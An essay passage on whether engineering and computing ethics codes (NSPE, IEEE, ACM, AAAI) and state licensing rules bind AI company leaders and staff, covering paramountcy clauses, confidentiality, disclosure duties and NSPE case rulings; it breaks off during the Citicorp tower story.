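# Engineering and computing ethics codes on public safety, and whether they bind the leaders and staff of AI companies

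## Who writes engineering ethics codes and what force they have

An engineering ethics code is a written set of duties that engineers owe to the public, to their employers and clients, and to one another. In the United States, professional societies, which are voluntary associations, adopt codes for their members, while state licensing boards write rules of conduct for the engineers they license. Most engineering codes include a paramountcy clause, which requires engineers to hold the safety, health and welfare of the public paramount. Schwartz (2017), in *Engineering Society Codes of Ethics*, traces the codes to the growth of the technical disciplines in the 19th century and contrasts engineers with lawyers and doctors, whose first obligation is to the client or patient.

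Many people who run or work at AI companies say their technology could cause a catastrophe, meaning mass death, human extinction or a permanent loss of human control, and AI researchers made further public statements about such risks in September 2026. An executive at an AI company may believe that the company's product could kill a great many people. Whether a professional code requires that executive to say so depends partly on the code's wording, but first on whether the code applies to the executive at all. That depends on who wrote the code and what they can do to someone who ignores it.

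### Society codes and state rules

A society's code applies to people because they chose to join. Schwartz, who was general counsel of the National Society of Professional Engineers (NSPE) when he surveyed the field, found that some societies offer their codes as general guidance while others set penalties for violations. The codes also range from a few lines of principle to long lists of rules with commentary.

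US engineering societies' codes of ethics mostly agree on public safety. The National Council of Examiners for Engineering and Surveying (NCEES), which drafts model laws and rules for the state boards, compares twelve of these codes, as they stood in 2019, in its *Summary of US Engineering Societies' Codes of Ethics*. Eight use the words "hold paramount" for the public's safety, including those of the civil, chemical and mechanical engineering societies. The transportation engineers' code uses the weaker phrase "due regard".

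State rules, by contrast, get their force from licensing law. A professional engineer, or PE, holds a state licence to offer engineering services to the public, and the state sets conditions on that licence. *A Comparison between the NSPE Code of Ethics and the Board Rules* (Pitts, 2024), a talk an official of Oklahoma's licensing board gave to the state's engineers, describes how this works there. Oklahoma law forbids anyone without a licence to practise engineering or to use a title that suggests they are an engineer. The board's rules of conduct bind every licensee and every firm the state permits to offer engineering services.

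The Illinois Department of Financial and Professional Regulation's *Standards of Professional Conduct*, last amended in July 2025, also bind every licensee and authorised design firm. The Illinois General Assembly's *Grounds for disciplinary action* allows the state to suspend or revoke a licence for failure to comply with its engineering rules, and to add a fine of up to $10,000 per violation. The State of Oklahoma's *Allegations of violations* similarly lets a majority of the board members sitting, after a hearing, reprimand or fine the engineer, put the licence on probation, or take it away.

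The two sources of rules overlap heavily in content, partly because many boards work from the same template. NCEES publishes its *Model Rules* (2023) so that states will have roughly uniform rules, as it explains in the preface. The first duty in the Illinois standards, that a licensee's "first and foremost responsibility" is to the public, matches the NCEES model almost word for word.

State rules also closely resemble NSPE's code. Pitts compared the code with Oklahoma's rules, and the similarity is clearest in the rule for engineers whose judgment is overruled. Both require the engineer to notify the employer or client "and such other authority as may be appropriate". Oklahoma's rule is slightly broader, since it covers danger to the public's health or welfare as well as to life or property.

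Pitts found that NSPE's code and Oklahoma's rules each contain requirements the other lacks. NSPE's code requires engineers to notify the proper authorities and withdraw from a project if a client insists on plans that fall below engineering standards. Pitts found no matching Oklahoma rule, so an engineer there who refused to seal such plans but stayed on the job would violate NSPE's code but might break no state rule by staying. Oklahoma also has no counterpart to NSPE's requirement that engineers acknowledge their errors. NSPE, in turn, has no equivalent to Oklahoma's rule that a licensee who thinks another licensee's work contains an error that could affect the public must try to tell that person, and must go to the board if nobody resolves the matter.

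A professional society's code and a state board's rules can differ in legal standing even where the wording is the same. NSPE's code used to forbid competitive bidding, in which engineers compete for a job on price. Federal courts found that the ban violated antitrust law, in a case that reached the Supreme Court in 1978, and NSPE had to drop it. According to a statement NSPE still prints beneath its code, the decision did not affect the state boards' own rules, including any against competitive bidding. A state board could therefore go on imposing such a ban on everyone with a licence, even though NSPE could not lawfully impose one on its members.

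The penalties differ just as sharply. In Schwartz's example, the state may take away the licence of an engineer who seals work without properly supervising it, and the engineer's society may separately suspend or expel them. Only losing the licence stops a person from lawfully offering engineering services to the public. Under the enforcement procedures in place in 2022, the Association for Computing Machinery (ACM), the main society for computing, could impose sanctions ranging from a letter of admonishment, through bans on attending its conferences or publishing in its journals, to expulsion. These could hurt an academic whose career depends on ACM publications, but they would barely affect a software executive who never publishes, who could keep the same job. Expulsions seem to be uncommon. In Xconomy's *New Ethics Code Urges Tech Firms and Coders To Avoid Harming Society* (2018), Don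 Gotterbarn, who chaired the task force behind ACM's current code, recalls that the society disciplined or expelled some members under the previous code, but not many.

State boards can impose heavier penalties, but they can enforce their rules of conduct only against people and firms inside the licensing system. They can also act against misuse of a licence. For example, the Texas Board of Professional Engineers and Land Surveyors (2026), in *Disciplinary & Administrative Actions*, reported that it had ordered one man to pay $3,000 and to stop using an engineer's seal without the engineer's permission. But this power does not require people who never sought a licence to put the public first, and many states let engineers employed by a company work on its products without one, under a rule called the industrial exemption.

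### NSPE, IEEE and ACM

Three societies matter most for AI. They are very different in size and in whom they admit.

NSPE, founded in 1934, represents licensed engineers of every discipline. It is small, reporting more than 19,000 members in 2026. Applicants need a professional engineer (PE) licence or an engineer-in-training or engineering intern certificate, which is a step towards a full licence, though NSPE may also admit engineers licensed in other countries. NSPE's *Our Members* reports that 96% of members are PEs or interns.

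Most licensed engineers do not belong to NSPE. Its *National Engineering Society Names Stacey Ober Its Vice President* describes the society as supporting over 500,000 professional engineers. If that is a fair count of licensed engineers, about one in 26 is a member. The society's influence comes more from its code, which was last revised in 2019 and closely resembles the state rules.

The Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers (IEEE) is nearly thirty times larger than NSPE, with over 533,000 members in more than 190 countries, more than 69 percent of them outside the United States. Two older American societies merged to form it in 1963. Its members are engineers, scientists and people in related fields, including teachers and students, and they do not need a licence. Every member agrees to abide by the IEEE Code of Ethics when joining. The code is much shorter than NSPE's. Its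 first commitment combines the paramountcy clause with a promise "to disclose promptly factors that might endanger the public or the environment", which makes it the most obviously relevant of the three codes to an executive who is keeping quiet about a danger. But executives make that promise only if they join IEEE. IEEE says only individuals can join, so an AI company cannot take on the commitment for its staff, even if it subscribes to IEEE's publications.

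The Association for Computing Machinery (ACM) describes itself as the world's largest computing society and brings together teachers, researchers and working professionals. Its secretary/treasurer, Crick (2026), reports in *New role* that it had 103,009 members in its 2025 financial year, more than half of them outside the United States. It does not require members to hold a licence.

The current code, which ACM (2018) adopted in June of that year, has an unusually broad scope. It addresses all "computing professionals", a term that includes students, instructors and "anyone who uses computing technology in an impactful way". That definition covers the head of an AI company, whatever they studied and whether or not they still write code. The preamble also makes the public good "the paramount consideration" in weighing the code's principles against one another.

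Although the ACM code addresses a wider group, ACM requires only its members to commit to it. ACM can discipline only those members and the members of its special interest groups, which are smaller bodies for particular research areas. The code is meant to "inspire and guide", but it is also a basis for action against violations, and ACM's president at the time called it a contract among professionals. It therefore does not fit neatly into either of Schwartz's categories, codes that guide and codes that punish.

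### Three senses of "bound"

People who argue about whether AI executives are "bound" by engineering ethics often mean different things by the word. It can refer to at least three kinds of duty, and a person can have one without the others.

A moral duty applies regardless of what a person has signed. Suppose a programmer who belongs to no professional society discovers that the software in a hospital's drug pumps sometimes delivers ten times the right dose. Nearly everyone would agree the programmer should warn the hospital. A code may describe that duty well and help the programmer think about whom to tell, but the duty does not come from the code. ACM can appeal only to this kind of duty when it addresses non-members.

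A person takes on a membership duty by joining an organization. An electrical engineer who joins IEEE promises, as a condition of membership, to promptly disclose dangers such as a battery design that tends to catch fire. If she learns of such a danger and says nothing, a colleague can report her to IEEE's ethics line. If she resigns from IEEE, her duty ends and IEEE loses most of its power to act against her.

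Legal duties come from the state, and those in the licensing rules fall on people with licences. If a professional engineer (PE) in Illinois warns that a footbridge is unsafe and a manager overrules the warning, the engineer must notify the employer or client and any other appropriate authority. Engineers who fail to do so risk a fine or the loss of their licence, whether or not they belong to NSPE. Other laws, such as those on employment or fraud, can create legal duties for people without a licence, but those duties don't depend on being an engineer.

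A licensed member of the National Society of Professional Engineers (NSPE) who sees a danger in a design has a moral reason to speak, a promise to the society to keep and an obligation to the state. The position of an AI executive is harder because the moral reason can exist without the other two. One may think that the executive plainly ought to speak, and also that no professional society or licensing board has standing to demand it.

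Engineers who work for a corporation keep their individual duties. NSPE added a note to its code explaining that real people perform professional services and set a company's policies, so the form of the business should not affect whether its engineers comply. The code also forbids engineers to use a corporation as a "cloak" for unethical acts. An engineer who runs a company therefore cannot use its corporate form as an excuse, but the code still does not cover a chief executive who is not an engineer.

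### What the leaders of AI companies studied

Most of the best-known leaders of AI companies did not train as engineers, as licensing boards define the term. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, studied physics and earned a doctorate at Princeton for research on neural circuits. His co-founder Jared Kaplan is a theoretical physicist. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind has a degree in computer science from Cambridge and a doctorate in cognitive neuroscience from University College London. Elon Musk, who founded xAI, has bachelor's degrees in physics and economics. Sam Altman of OpenAI studied computer science at Stanford for two years and left without a degree, and Mark Zuckerberg of Meta left Harvard without one.

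Some heads of the larger technology companies did study engineering, including Sundar Pichai of Google (metallurgical) and Satya Nadella of Microsoft (electrical). But an engineering degree confers neither a licence nor membership of a professional society. Pichai and Nadella would have to apply for a licence before a state board's rules of conduct applied to them. Joining IEEE or ACM is much easier. Those societies serve physicists and computer scientists, among others, so most of these leaders could take on the duties of membership by doing little more than filling in a form and paying the dues.

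## What it means to hold public safety paramount

An AI executive who joined IEEE would promise "to hold paramount the safety, health, and welfare of the public". NSPE's code contains the same clause. *Engineering Codes of Ethics* (Luegenbiehl and Davis, 1992) defines a paramount duty as one that takes precedence over all others. Taken literally, this definition could rule out most engineering, since almost anything an engineer builds puts somebody at some risk. What the clause requires in practice therefore depends largely on which other duties it outranks, and when.

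### The wording today

The 2019 revision of NSPE's code only added a rule about treating people with respect and without discrimination, and NSPE's (2026) history of the code mentions no later change. IEEE's current code includes holding public safety paramount in the same promise as ethical design and protecting other people's privacy.

ACM's code is about the "public good", which is broader than safety. Its preamble calls the public good paramount and "always the primary consideration". The drafters strengthened this wording, changing "a" primary consideration in an earlier draft to "the" primary consideration in a later one (ACM, 2017). According to a footnote, they put support for the public good at the start because it is the code's highest principle. They still kept a warning that the code "is not an algorithm for solving ethical problems".

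The Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), a scientific society for AI researchers, adapted its code from ACM's, largely by replacing "computing professionals" with "AI professionals". AAAI's version keeps both the words "primary" and "paramount". It also gives leaders a heightened responsibility for its principles, including that the public good should be the central concern in all professional computing work. Of the codes compared here, AAAI's most directly describes the head of an AI company.

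ACM and the IEEE Computer Society also wrote a joint code for software engineers. The preamble to its short version refers to engineers' "commitment to the health, safety and welfare of the public", and the full version makes that concern primary.

### From the client first to the public first

The earliest American engineering codes put the client first. In March 1912 the American Institute of Electrical Engineers, one of IEEE's two predecessors, told its members to treat protecting a client's or employer's interests as their "first professional obligation". Members also had to try to remedy dangerous defects, but had to report them only to the client or employer. Their duties to the public were mostly educational, such as discouraging exaggerated claims in the press. The code that the civil engineers adopted in 1914 had six rules, none of which concerned public safety; they prohibited things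 like boastful advertising and undercutting another engineer's fees.

As early as 1924, the American Association of Engineers, which wanted to bring all engineers into one body, adopted a much stronger rule. Its principles began by making the duty to public welfare "paramount to all other obligations". But according to Luegenbiehl and Davis, who reprint these codes, none of the early attempts at a common code achieved much.

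In 1947, all eight major engineering organizations adopted or assented to a milder common code, the canons of the Engineers' Council for Professional Development, a joint body of engineering societies. According to a PDHengineer training course, the canons said engineers should "have due regard for the safety of life and health of the public". An engineer can have due regard for safety and still decide that something else matters more. The council revised its code in 1963, 1974 and 1977, and the modern clause, "hold paramount", appeared no later than the text its directors approved in October 1977.

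NSPE's *History of the Code of Ethics for Engineers* records that the society approved the council's canons in 1946, replaced them with its own code in 1964 and reformatted that code in 1981. By January 1987, the requirement to hold public safety paramount appeared twice in the code, as its first canon and as its first rule of practice.

IEEE took much longer to call safety paramount. Its 1979 code required members to "protect" the public's safety and to speak out against abuses. The code had a similar effect indirectly, because members had to serve their employers faithfully only where this was consistent with the rest of the code. IEEE's board approved a shorter code in August 1990. IEEE's *Code of Ethics* in that period had members "accept responsibility in making engineering decisions consistent with" the public's safety, health and welfare. By the revision that IEEE (2013) approved,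 the word "engineering" had been removed, which extended the promise to members' other decisions, but safety still had no explicit priority. NCEES's comparison of codes gives IEEE's 2017 text, in which members promise "to hold paramount" the public's safety.

### How far safety outranks everything else

Suppose an engineer is designing a water-treatment plant for a small town, and the design already meets every standard. An extra disinfection line would cost $30 million. Over the plant's lifetime, it would cut the chance that contaminated water kills someone from 2 in 100,000 to 1 in 100,000, or $3 trillion per life saved. If safety always outranks other duties, the engineer has to insist on the extra line, and then on another. If safety is only the weightiest consideration, the engineer can decide that such a small gain isn't worth the money.

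The weighing approach gives a sensible answer here, but it gives wrong answers in other cases. Suppose the contractor wants to leave out a contamination alarm to finish early and collect a bonus. If safety is only one factor to weigh, even the heaviest, a large enough bonus would justify leaving out the alarm, which is the kind of trade the clause is meant to prevent.

Luegenbiehl and Davis take something from both approaches. They think engineers can hold safety paramount and still put people in some danger, since no rational engineer would endorse a code that ruled out airplanes, mountain tunnels and chemical plants. But they don't let engineers weigh private interests against the public's. In one of their cases, an engineer learns that a colleague has been bribing officials. She may consider her own interests, the colleague's or her profession's only to choose among the options that best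 protect the public, when several do so equally well. Philosophers call this lexical priority, by analogy with a dictionary, where the second letter of a word affects its place only when the first letters match.

On this view, the contractor's bonus counts for nothing against the alarm. The $30 million does count if the town's taxpayers would have to pay it, because the clause protects the public's welfare as well as its safety, and the town might save far more lives by spending the money on ambulances. The engineer can then turn down the extra line without putting anything ahead of the public. This seems the best reading of the clause, but "welfare" is so broad that an executive whose product endangers people can always argue that its benefits to the public outweigh the danger.

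The duty also depends on who counts as "the public". Luegenbiehl and Davis take it to mean people who are vulnerable to an engineer's work because they lack the information, technical knowledge or time to protect themselves. A test driver who knows that a car's brakes may fail, and is free to refuse the drive, is not part of the public with respect to the brakes, but pedestrians are. An engineer can therefore sometimes meet the duty by explaining a risk to the people exposed to it and letting them choose whether to accept it. That would not work for a catastrophic risk from AI, because most people could not opt out.

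Some societies' codes settle more of this. The American Society of Civil Engineers (ASCE) used to have a "hold paramount" canon like NSPE's. Many members assumed that this canon overrode the others, but ASCE (2021) acknowledges that the code did not make this clear. ASCE's new code lists five groups of stakeholders in order of priority, and ASCE (2020) explains that protecting the public comes "first and foremost". ASCE's *Code of Ethics* adds that this duty "takes precedence over all other responsibilities". By contrast, under the petroleum engineers' code, according to NCEES's comparison, members should seek measures that make harm to the public "as low as reasonably practicable", which openly allows them to consider cost.

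### Professional duties only

The canons in NSPE's code apply to engineers "in the fulfillment of their professional duties". This phrase limits the paramountcy clause to professional work but does not weaken it there. Luegenbiehl and Davis give the example of a parent who drives a child to school instead of using the bus. The extra car slightly raises the risk of a road death, but ordinary morality allows parents to give their own children's interests special weight. The code leaves an engineer as free as anyone else to make that choice. However, an engineer who designs the junction outside the school cannot make it more dangerous for other children in order to shorten their own family's drive.

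The boundary is harder to draw for managers. Luegenbiehl and Davis treat conduct as a matter of engineering ethics if it uses engineering knowledge, or power that someone holds partly because they are an engineer. By that test, an engineer who runs a company is still doing professional work when deciding whether a product is safe enough to release.

NCEES's model rule for licensees has a narrower limit, "when performing services for clients and employers". It would not cover a licensee on holiday who noticed a crack in a hotel balcony, though most people would still expect a warning. NSPE's first rule of practice still had the limit in 1987 but now repeats the paramountcy clause without it. Removing the limit may not change much, since the whole code "deals with professional services", according to a note to it.

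### Loyalty and confidentiality

NSPE's code also requires engineers to act "for each employer or client as faithful agents or trustees". This is usually compatible with protecting the public, since few employers gain when a building collapses. Schwartz describes faithful agency as a duty to be open with the employer and to act for its benefit, balanced against other duties such as public safety, so it does not require blind obedience when the two conflict.

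NSPE's Board of Ethical Review, which has given guidance on hypothetical cases since 1954, considered a conflict of this kind in software. A company wanted an engineer to write code for power-plant equipment that would make it under-report pollution in data routinely sent to state and federal officials. The board concluded that the engineer could not ethically write the code and should offer to try to develop a different program.

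An engineer can refuse work like this without revealing anything, but warning outsiders often means revealing an employer's secrets. NSPE's rules on doing that are inconsistent. One rule forbids engineers to reveal information without consent "except as authorized or required by law or this Code". A later rule, which has no exception, forbids them to disclose confidential information about an employer's business or technical processes without consent. An engineer with a secret test result showing that a product is dangerous could therefore read the earlier rule as permitting disclosure even though the later one forbids it.

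The sensible solution is to read the exception into both rules. Otherwise an employer could block the code's own requirement to notify an outside authority by withholding consent. Schwartz agrees that an employer's restrictions cannot prevent an engineer from telling the appropriate people about a danger to the public or a serious violation of law. In general, though, an engineer who breaks a confidence violates an ethical duty and may face a reprimand from the society.

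NCEES's comparison shows that other societies handle the conflict differently. Nuclear engineers may disclose proprietary information when the rest of their code or the law requires it. The mechanical engineers' code allows disclosure only when the law or a court order requires it. The chemical engineers' code directs members to hold safety paramount and to consider disclosure beyond their employer if a danger warrants it, but it also refers to "never breaching confidentiality".

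IEEE's current code has no clause on faithful agency or employers' secrets. The 1979 code had clauses on both and made them subject to its other provisions. An AI researcher who belongs to IEEE may still have signed a confidentiality agreement with an employer, but the code does not add to the agreement's force.

Under ACM's code, computing professionals should protect confidential information, including trade secrets, research data and business strategies, unless it is evidence that someone has violated the law, an organization's rules or the code itself. Even then, they should disclose it only to "appropriate authorities", after considering whether doing so is consistent with the code. The drafts that ACM compared in 2017 were more permissive, since they also allowed disclosure whenever another principle of the code required it.

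Suppose an employee of an AI company has confidential test results showing that a new model could help someone make a dangerous virus, and nobody has broken a law or a company rule. Under the drafts, the employee could have relied directly on the principle of avoiding harm. Under the final text, the employee has to argue that the results are evidence of a violation of the code, perhaps because managers know about the risk and are ignoring it. That argument is harder to make, though it might well succeed. AAAI's code has the same rule as ACM's final text.

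### Florman's objection

Samuel Florman, an American civil engineer and essayist, thought that this kind of ethics gave engineers' consciences too large a role. He was mainly concerned with who should decide how safe things must be, whereas the philosopher John Ladd attacked the whole idea of a professional code of ethics. Florman thought the public should set safety standards through laws and regulations, and engineers should then meet them. Two conscientious engineers might demand very different safety margins for the same bridge, and neither has a mandate to decide how much the public should pay for safety.

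The Supreme Court took a somewhat similar position in the 1978 case over NSPE's bidding ban. NSPE had argued that price competition would lead engineers to cut corners on safety. By NSPE's account, the court concluded that lawful standards and regulation, rather than private restraints on the market, should address that concern. But the case was about engineers acting together to limit competition, and the ruling does not justify an individual engineer in approving an unsafe design or keeping quiet about it.

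Florman's view seems right for ordinary cases. Few people would want a town to have to spend $30 million on an extra disinfection line because one engineer felt bound by conscience to require it. NSPE's code partly supports his view, since it requires engineers to approve only documents that conform to applicable standards. New technology is more difficult, because there may be no standards to apply. Luegenbiehl and Davis make this point about NSPE's 1987 code, which tied safety to "accepted standards" and so gave little help with a design too new to have any. Regulators can't write rules about dangers they don't know of, and the engineers working on such a design may be the only people who know enough to judge whether it is safe.

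Luegenbiehl and Davis also argue that following a shared code is different from following one's private conscience. If an engineer objects to a dangerous project on purely personal grounds, the employer can find a replacement who has no such qualms, but if engineers in general put safety first, the replacement will object too. This is a good reply as long as engineers do follow the code. Luegenbiehl and Davis accept that if they didn't, the code would have no force and an engineer would have to fall back on private judgment, which is what Florman distrusted.

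None of this settles how safe a system must be when the law doesn't specify. AAAI's code gives a partial answer for AI, which is that developers who cannot reliably predict a system's future risks should reassess those risks frequently as the system evolves in use, or not deploy it. But the code doesn't set a tolerable level of risk, and Florman's argument is a good reason for a legislature to set one.

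## When a code requires disclosure, and to whom

The NSPE, IEEE and ACM codes agree fairly closely on putting the public first, but they differ a good deal on when a member must report a danger and to whom.

### NSPE's rule, part by part

The main reporting clause in NSPE's code, rule II.1.a, applies when "engineers' judgment is overruled under circumstances that endanger life or property". Engineers must then notify their employer or client "and such other authority as may be appropriate".

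The rule applies only when an engineer has made a judgment, which requires more than a worry. Elsewhere, the code allows engineers to express technical opinions in public if they know the facts and are competent in the subject. NSPE's Board of Ethical Review has used that test to decide when a concern is firm enough to count as a judgment.

The rule applies only if someone then overrules the engineer. Suppose an engineer at a lift manufacturer finds that a control board sometimes opens the doors between floors. The rule requires her to call a regulator if her manager ships the lifts anyway, but not if he stops shipments and recalls them, because then nobody has overruled her. An engineer who runs a company might never trigger the rule, because few people can overrule a chief executive. The paramountcy clause would still apply, but it doesn't specify whom to tell.

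NSPE's code used to be broader. The version its board applied in *Knowledge of Information Damaging to Client's Interest* (1976) required engineers to notify the proper authority of "any observed conditions which endanger public safety and health", whether or not anyone had overruled them. By the time of NSPE's *Duty of Government Engineer* (1992), engineers had this duty only if they were overruled, but it still covered dangers to the public's health and welfare. The current rule mentions only life and property, so it arguably doesn't cover factory noise that slowly damages the neighbours' hearing, which the older versions would have covered.

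The word "and" in the rule means that telling the employer is not enough if another authority ought to know. The employer has usually heard the advice already and rejected it, so notifying the employer presumably means explaining the consequences, as the 1976 code required. The rule doesn't identify the other authority or mention the public.

Other parts of the code partly fill these gaps. Engineers must advise a client or employer when they believe a project will not succeed, and the board counts an unsafe project as unsuccessful. Engineers must also report any alleged violation of the code to professional bodies and, when relevant, to public authorities. An engineer who knows that a colleague is hiding a danger may therefore have to report it even if nobody has overruled either of them.

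### The computing and electrical codes

IEEE's clause has none of NSPE's preconditions. Members agree to "disclose promptly factors that might endanger the public or the environment". The engineer at the lift company would have to disclose the fault as soon as she found it, even if her manager fixed it. But the clause does not specify whom she must tell. She could claim to have complied by telling her manager, and he could claim the same after telling his. The most natural reading is that members must tell someone who can protect the people in danger, and must tell others if that person does nothing. The head of a company would usually have to tell someone outside it.

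Principle 1.2 of ACM's code, on avoiding harm, obliges computing professionals to report "any signs of system risks" that could cause harm. If an organization's leaders fail to respond, it "may be necessary" to blow the whistle, meaning to report the danger outside the normal chain of command. Under the same principle, professionals should first assess the situation carefully, because misguided reports can themselves do harm. Principle 1.3, on honesty, calls for full disclosure of a system's capabilities, limitations and potential problems to "the appropriate parties".

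Principle 2.5, on evaluating systems, singles out only one technology, machine learning, and calls for "extraordinary care" in identifying and mitigating its risks. It also contains ACM's firmest language on reporting, that issues which might result in major risk "must be reported to appropriate parties". A separate principle encourages computing professionals to help the public understand the limitations and vulnerabilities of computer systems. That is closer to public disclosure, but it is a general duty to educate people and isn't tied to any particular event.

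The joint code for software engineers requires them to disclose "any actual or potential danger" that they reasonably believe to be associated with software. They should also raise significant violations of the code with the people involved, or go to the appropriate authorities if that is clearly impossible, counterproductive or dangerous. In an article published with the code, the IEEE-CS/ACM Joint Task Force called these its whistle-blowing clauses. The code also forbids managers to punish anyone for expressing ethical concerns about a project.

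| Clause | Trigger | Recipient | Strength |
|---|---|---|---|
| NSPE II.1.a | Someone overrules an engineer's judgment, endangering life or property | Employer or client, and any other appropriate authority | "Shall" |
| IEEE, first commitment | Factors that might endanger the public or the environment | None named | A promise to disclose "promptly" |
| ACM 1.2 | Signs of system risks that might result in harm | None named, though the text implies leaders first | An "obligation" to report; whistleblowing "may be necessary" |
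| ACM 1.3 | A system's capabilities, limitations and potential problems | "The appropriate parties" | "Should" |
| ACM 2.5 | Issues that might result in major risk | "Appropriate parties" | "Must" |
| Software engineers' code, 1.04 | Actual or potential danger that the engineer reasonably believes software poses | "Appropriate persons or authorities" | "Shall, as appropriate" |

Of these rules, only NSPE's applies solely to people who have been overruled. The automation engineers' code, which NCEES includes in its comparison, takes its list of recipients from NSPE's but requires members to notify them whenever anyone abuses the duty to put safety first. The computing codes set a much lower threshold for disclosure than NSPE's, but they leave more to the judgment of the person who has to report.

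### How serious and how certain the danger must be

NSPE has by far the largest body of rulings on these questions, though its *Board of Ethical Review Cases* warns that pre-1980 opinions may no longer be valid.

In Case 82-5, NSPE's board considered an engineer at a defence contractor who reviewed subcontractors' plans. He urged his managers to reject one subcontractor's work because he thought it would cause excessive costs and delays. They refused, put a critical memo in his file and placed him on probation for three months. The board concluded that he had no duty to keep pressing or to report the matter outside the company, but had "an ethical right to do so as a matter of personal conscience". He was alleging waste, and the code required engineers to withdraw and report only when the public was in danger. The board accepted that waste can be an ethical matter, since the public's "welfare"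 can include how the government spends its money, but it would not turn every such dispute into a duty that could get an engineer fired.

Six years later, in Case 88-6, the board found that an engineer did have a duty to report. The opinion, NSPE's *Whistleblowing*, describes a city engineer who warned that the sewage works could not handle waste from local food-processing plants in the rainy season. She told the city administrator and, privately, some members of the city council. The administrator threatened to fire her and put a technician in charge of the works. She stayed in her job and quietly advised the technician. During heavy storms that winter, the works' ponds were about to overflow into the river, and state law required the city to report this to the state's water pollution authority.

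The board decided that she should have gone to the state, because the city officials she told were the ones ignoring the problem and so were not the "proper authorities". It suggested that her duty to go to the state began when she was reasonably certain that the city would not act and, in her professional judgment, "a probable danger to the public safety and health then existed". The board acknowledged that engineers who report such dangers will often lose their jobs, but did not consider this an excuse.

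In Case 97-12, NSPE's board drew a general distinction between possible improprieties and "a probable or imminent danger to the public health and safety". An engineer had reported an engineering firm to a hotline for installing design software on more computers than its licence allowed. The board thought it unethical to do so without first raising the matter with the firm. Some readers took this to mean that engineers could tolerate lawbreaking by their employers. In a later opinion on the same facts, the board replied that engineers have a right and an obligation to report such violations "as appropriate", but should take reasonable steps to exhaust the alternatives first. So an engineer may have to report an employer's lawbreaking even when nobody is in danger. Whether there is danger matters more for how quickly the engineer should report outside the firm.

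None of these opinions gives a numerical threshold for "probable". The word cannot sensibly mean "more likely than not", because people living below a dam would want the state to know if an engineer thought it had a one in ten chance of bursting that spring.

The board has been clearer about evidence. In Case 97-13, which it summarises in NSPE's *Public Health and Safety* (2019), a consultant was inspecting the pavement of a bridge. A police officer had recently died there when his car broke through the wall and fell. The consultant noticed what looked like an older defect in the wall near the crash site. He told his client, who told the public agency responsible for the bridge, but he agreed to leave the defect out of his final report. The board approved because he had only looked at the wall and there was no sign that he had expertise in structures. It still required him to find out whether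 the agency corrected the problem, and to consider other steps if it did not.

A more recent NSPE opinion, *Balancing Client Directives and Public Welfare*, goes further in excusing silence. An engineer designing drainage for a new development began to worry that stormwater could contaminate a community's drinking water, but the client ran short of money and suspended the work before the engineer could assess the risk. The board found that the engineer did not have to tell even the client about the worry, because a "concern" does not rise to the level of "fact". After work resumed, further studies identified a risk of contamination. The board treated this risk as fact and decided that the engineer could not ethically continue if the client refused to pay for safeguards. The engineer had estimated the risk only qualitatively, so the board evidently does not require a precise probability.

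This is a reasonable way to stop engineers from raising alarms over nothing, but it also rewards them for not finishing the analysis, because a worried engineer who stops investigating has less to report. IEEE's "factors that might endanger" and ACM's "any signs of system risks" avoid that problem. A computing professional in the same position would probably have had to tell the client about the worry.

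The board's closest case to AI is number 16-5, on driverless cars. In NSPE's *Public Health, Safety, and Welfare*, a consultant to a carmaker sits on a team assessing how a driverless car should behave in an unavoidable crash, for example whether to hit a telephone pole and injure its passengers or hit a pedestrian. The board required him to state his safety concerns "clearly and unambiguously" to the team, look for technical options that would reduce the risks and, if necessary, propose further study before anyone used the system. It did not require him to tell a regulator.

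The board relied on Case 96-4, in which an engineer had tested software for nuclear, air-quality and water facilities. The software met existing standards but might fail draft standards about to appear. More testing would delay it by at least six months and raise the public's utility bills. The board thought the engineer should recommend testing on technical grounds alone and let the company weigh the delay and expense. Neither opinion requires the engineer to report outside the company, probably because the companies were still asking for advice and had not overruled either engineer. The opinions give little guidance on what the consultant should do if the carmaker heard his objections and sold the car anyway, but Case 88-6 suggests that he would then have to go to a regulator if he judged the danger probable.

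### Confidential facts and outside recipients

Engineers often learn of dangers in confidence. In Case 89-7, NSPE's *Duty To Report Safety Violations*, an engineer had agreed to keep his report on a 60-year-old apartment building confidential. He found the structure sound, but the owner told him the electrical and mechanical systems violated safety codes. The owner planned to sell the building "as is", with people still living in it. The engineer warned the owner that the tenants could be injured and briefly mentioned the conversation in his report, but told no one else.

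The board found this unethical. It applied the code's exception to confidentiality and concluded that public safety took precedence. The engineer was not an expert in electrical or mechanical systems, but unlike the bridge consultant, he didn't have to guess, because the owner had told him about the violations. The board also interpreted overruling an engineer broadly, since the owner had not disputed the engineer's judgment and had only declined to pay for repairs.

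In Case 18-5, a quality control engineer at a boiler manufacturer tested valves and switches from a cheaper supplier and found that they could be unsafe. He rejected the first shipment, but his supervisor, also a professional engineer, overruled him. When he took the matter to senior management, the supervisor fired him, and he then contacted a federal agency. The board found that he was justified in contacting the agency and that it was unethical to fire him. It emphasised that he had first tried to resolve a serious safety concern inside the company. The board was asked only whether he had acted ethically, but his case seems to meet every condition of rule II.1.a, so he probably had a duty as well as a right to tell the agency.

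The duty to notify can lapse if the authorities already know. In Case 92-4, a state environmental engineer refused to prepare a permit for a power plant that he thought would break air pollution standards, and his department authorised it anyway. The press covered the dispute and state authorities were investigating, so the board thought reporting it to them would be "a useless act". This reasoning depends on officials knowing the relevant facts, so it would not excuse an engineer with unpublished test results just because newspapers had reported that the product might be dangerous.

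The board is much warier of engineers who go straight to the public. NSPE's *Social Media Criticism*, Case 25-5, concerned an engineer with a large online following who had looked over parts of a bridge project at a public meeting. The engineer posted a video attacking the design as unsafe, without contacting the design firm or a regulator. The majority judged this unethical whether or not the criticism was true. One member dissented, arguing that the code did not apply to someone speaking as a member of the public and that the board would probably have given a letter to a newspaper the benefit of the doubt.

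The majority has a point about the order of steps, since the firm might have had a good answer. But the engineer in that case had weak evidence and mocked the firm's competence, so the opinion doesn't settle whether an engineer with strong evidence may go public after the company and the regulator have both refused to act.

### The Citicorp tower

In several of these cases, an engineer's employer or client refused to deal with a danger. In 1978, the people responsible for the Citicorp tower in New York did deal with one but kept it secret from the people at risk.

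William LeMessurier, the tower's structural engineer, had set its 59 storeys on four stilts. *The Fifty-Nine-Story Crisis* (Morgenstern, 1995) recounts that an engineering student writing a paper on the tower phoned him with questions in June 1978, a year after it was completed. According to Hoke, ASCE's general counsel, the questions led LeMessurier to discover that he had not properly accounted for diagonal winds. Experts told him that winds strong enough to bring the tower down came about once every 16 years (Design Observer, 2006). That is roughly a 6% chance in any year, and hurricane season was approaching.

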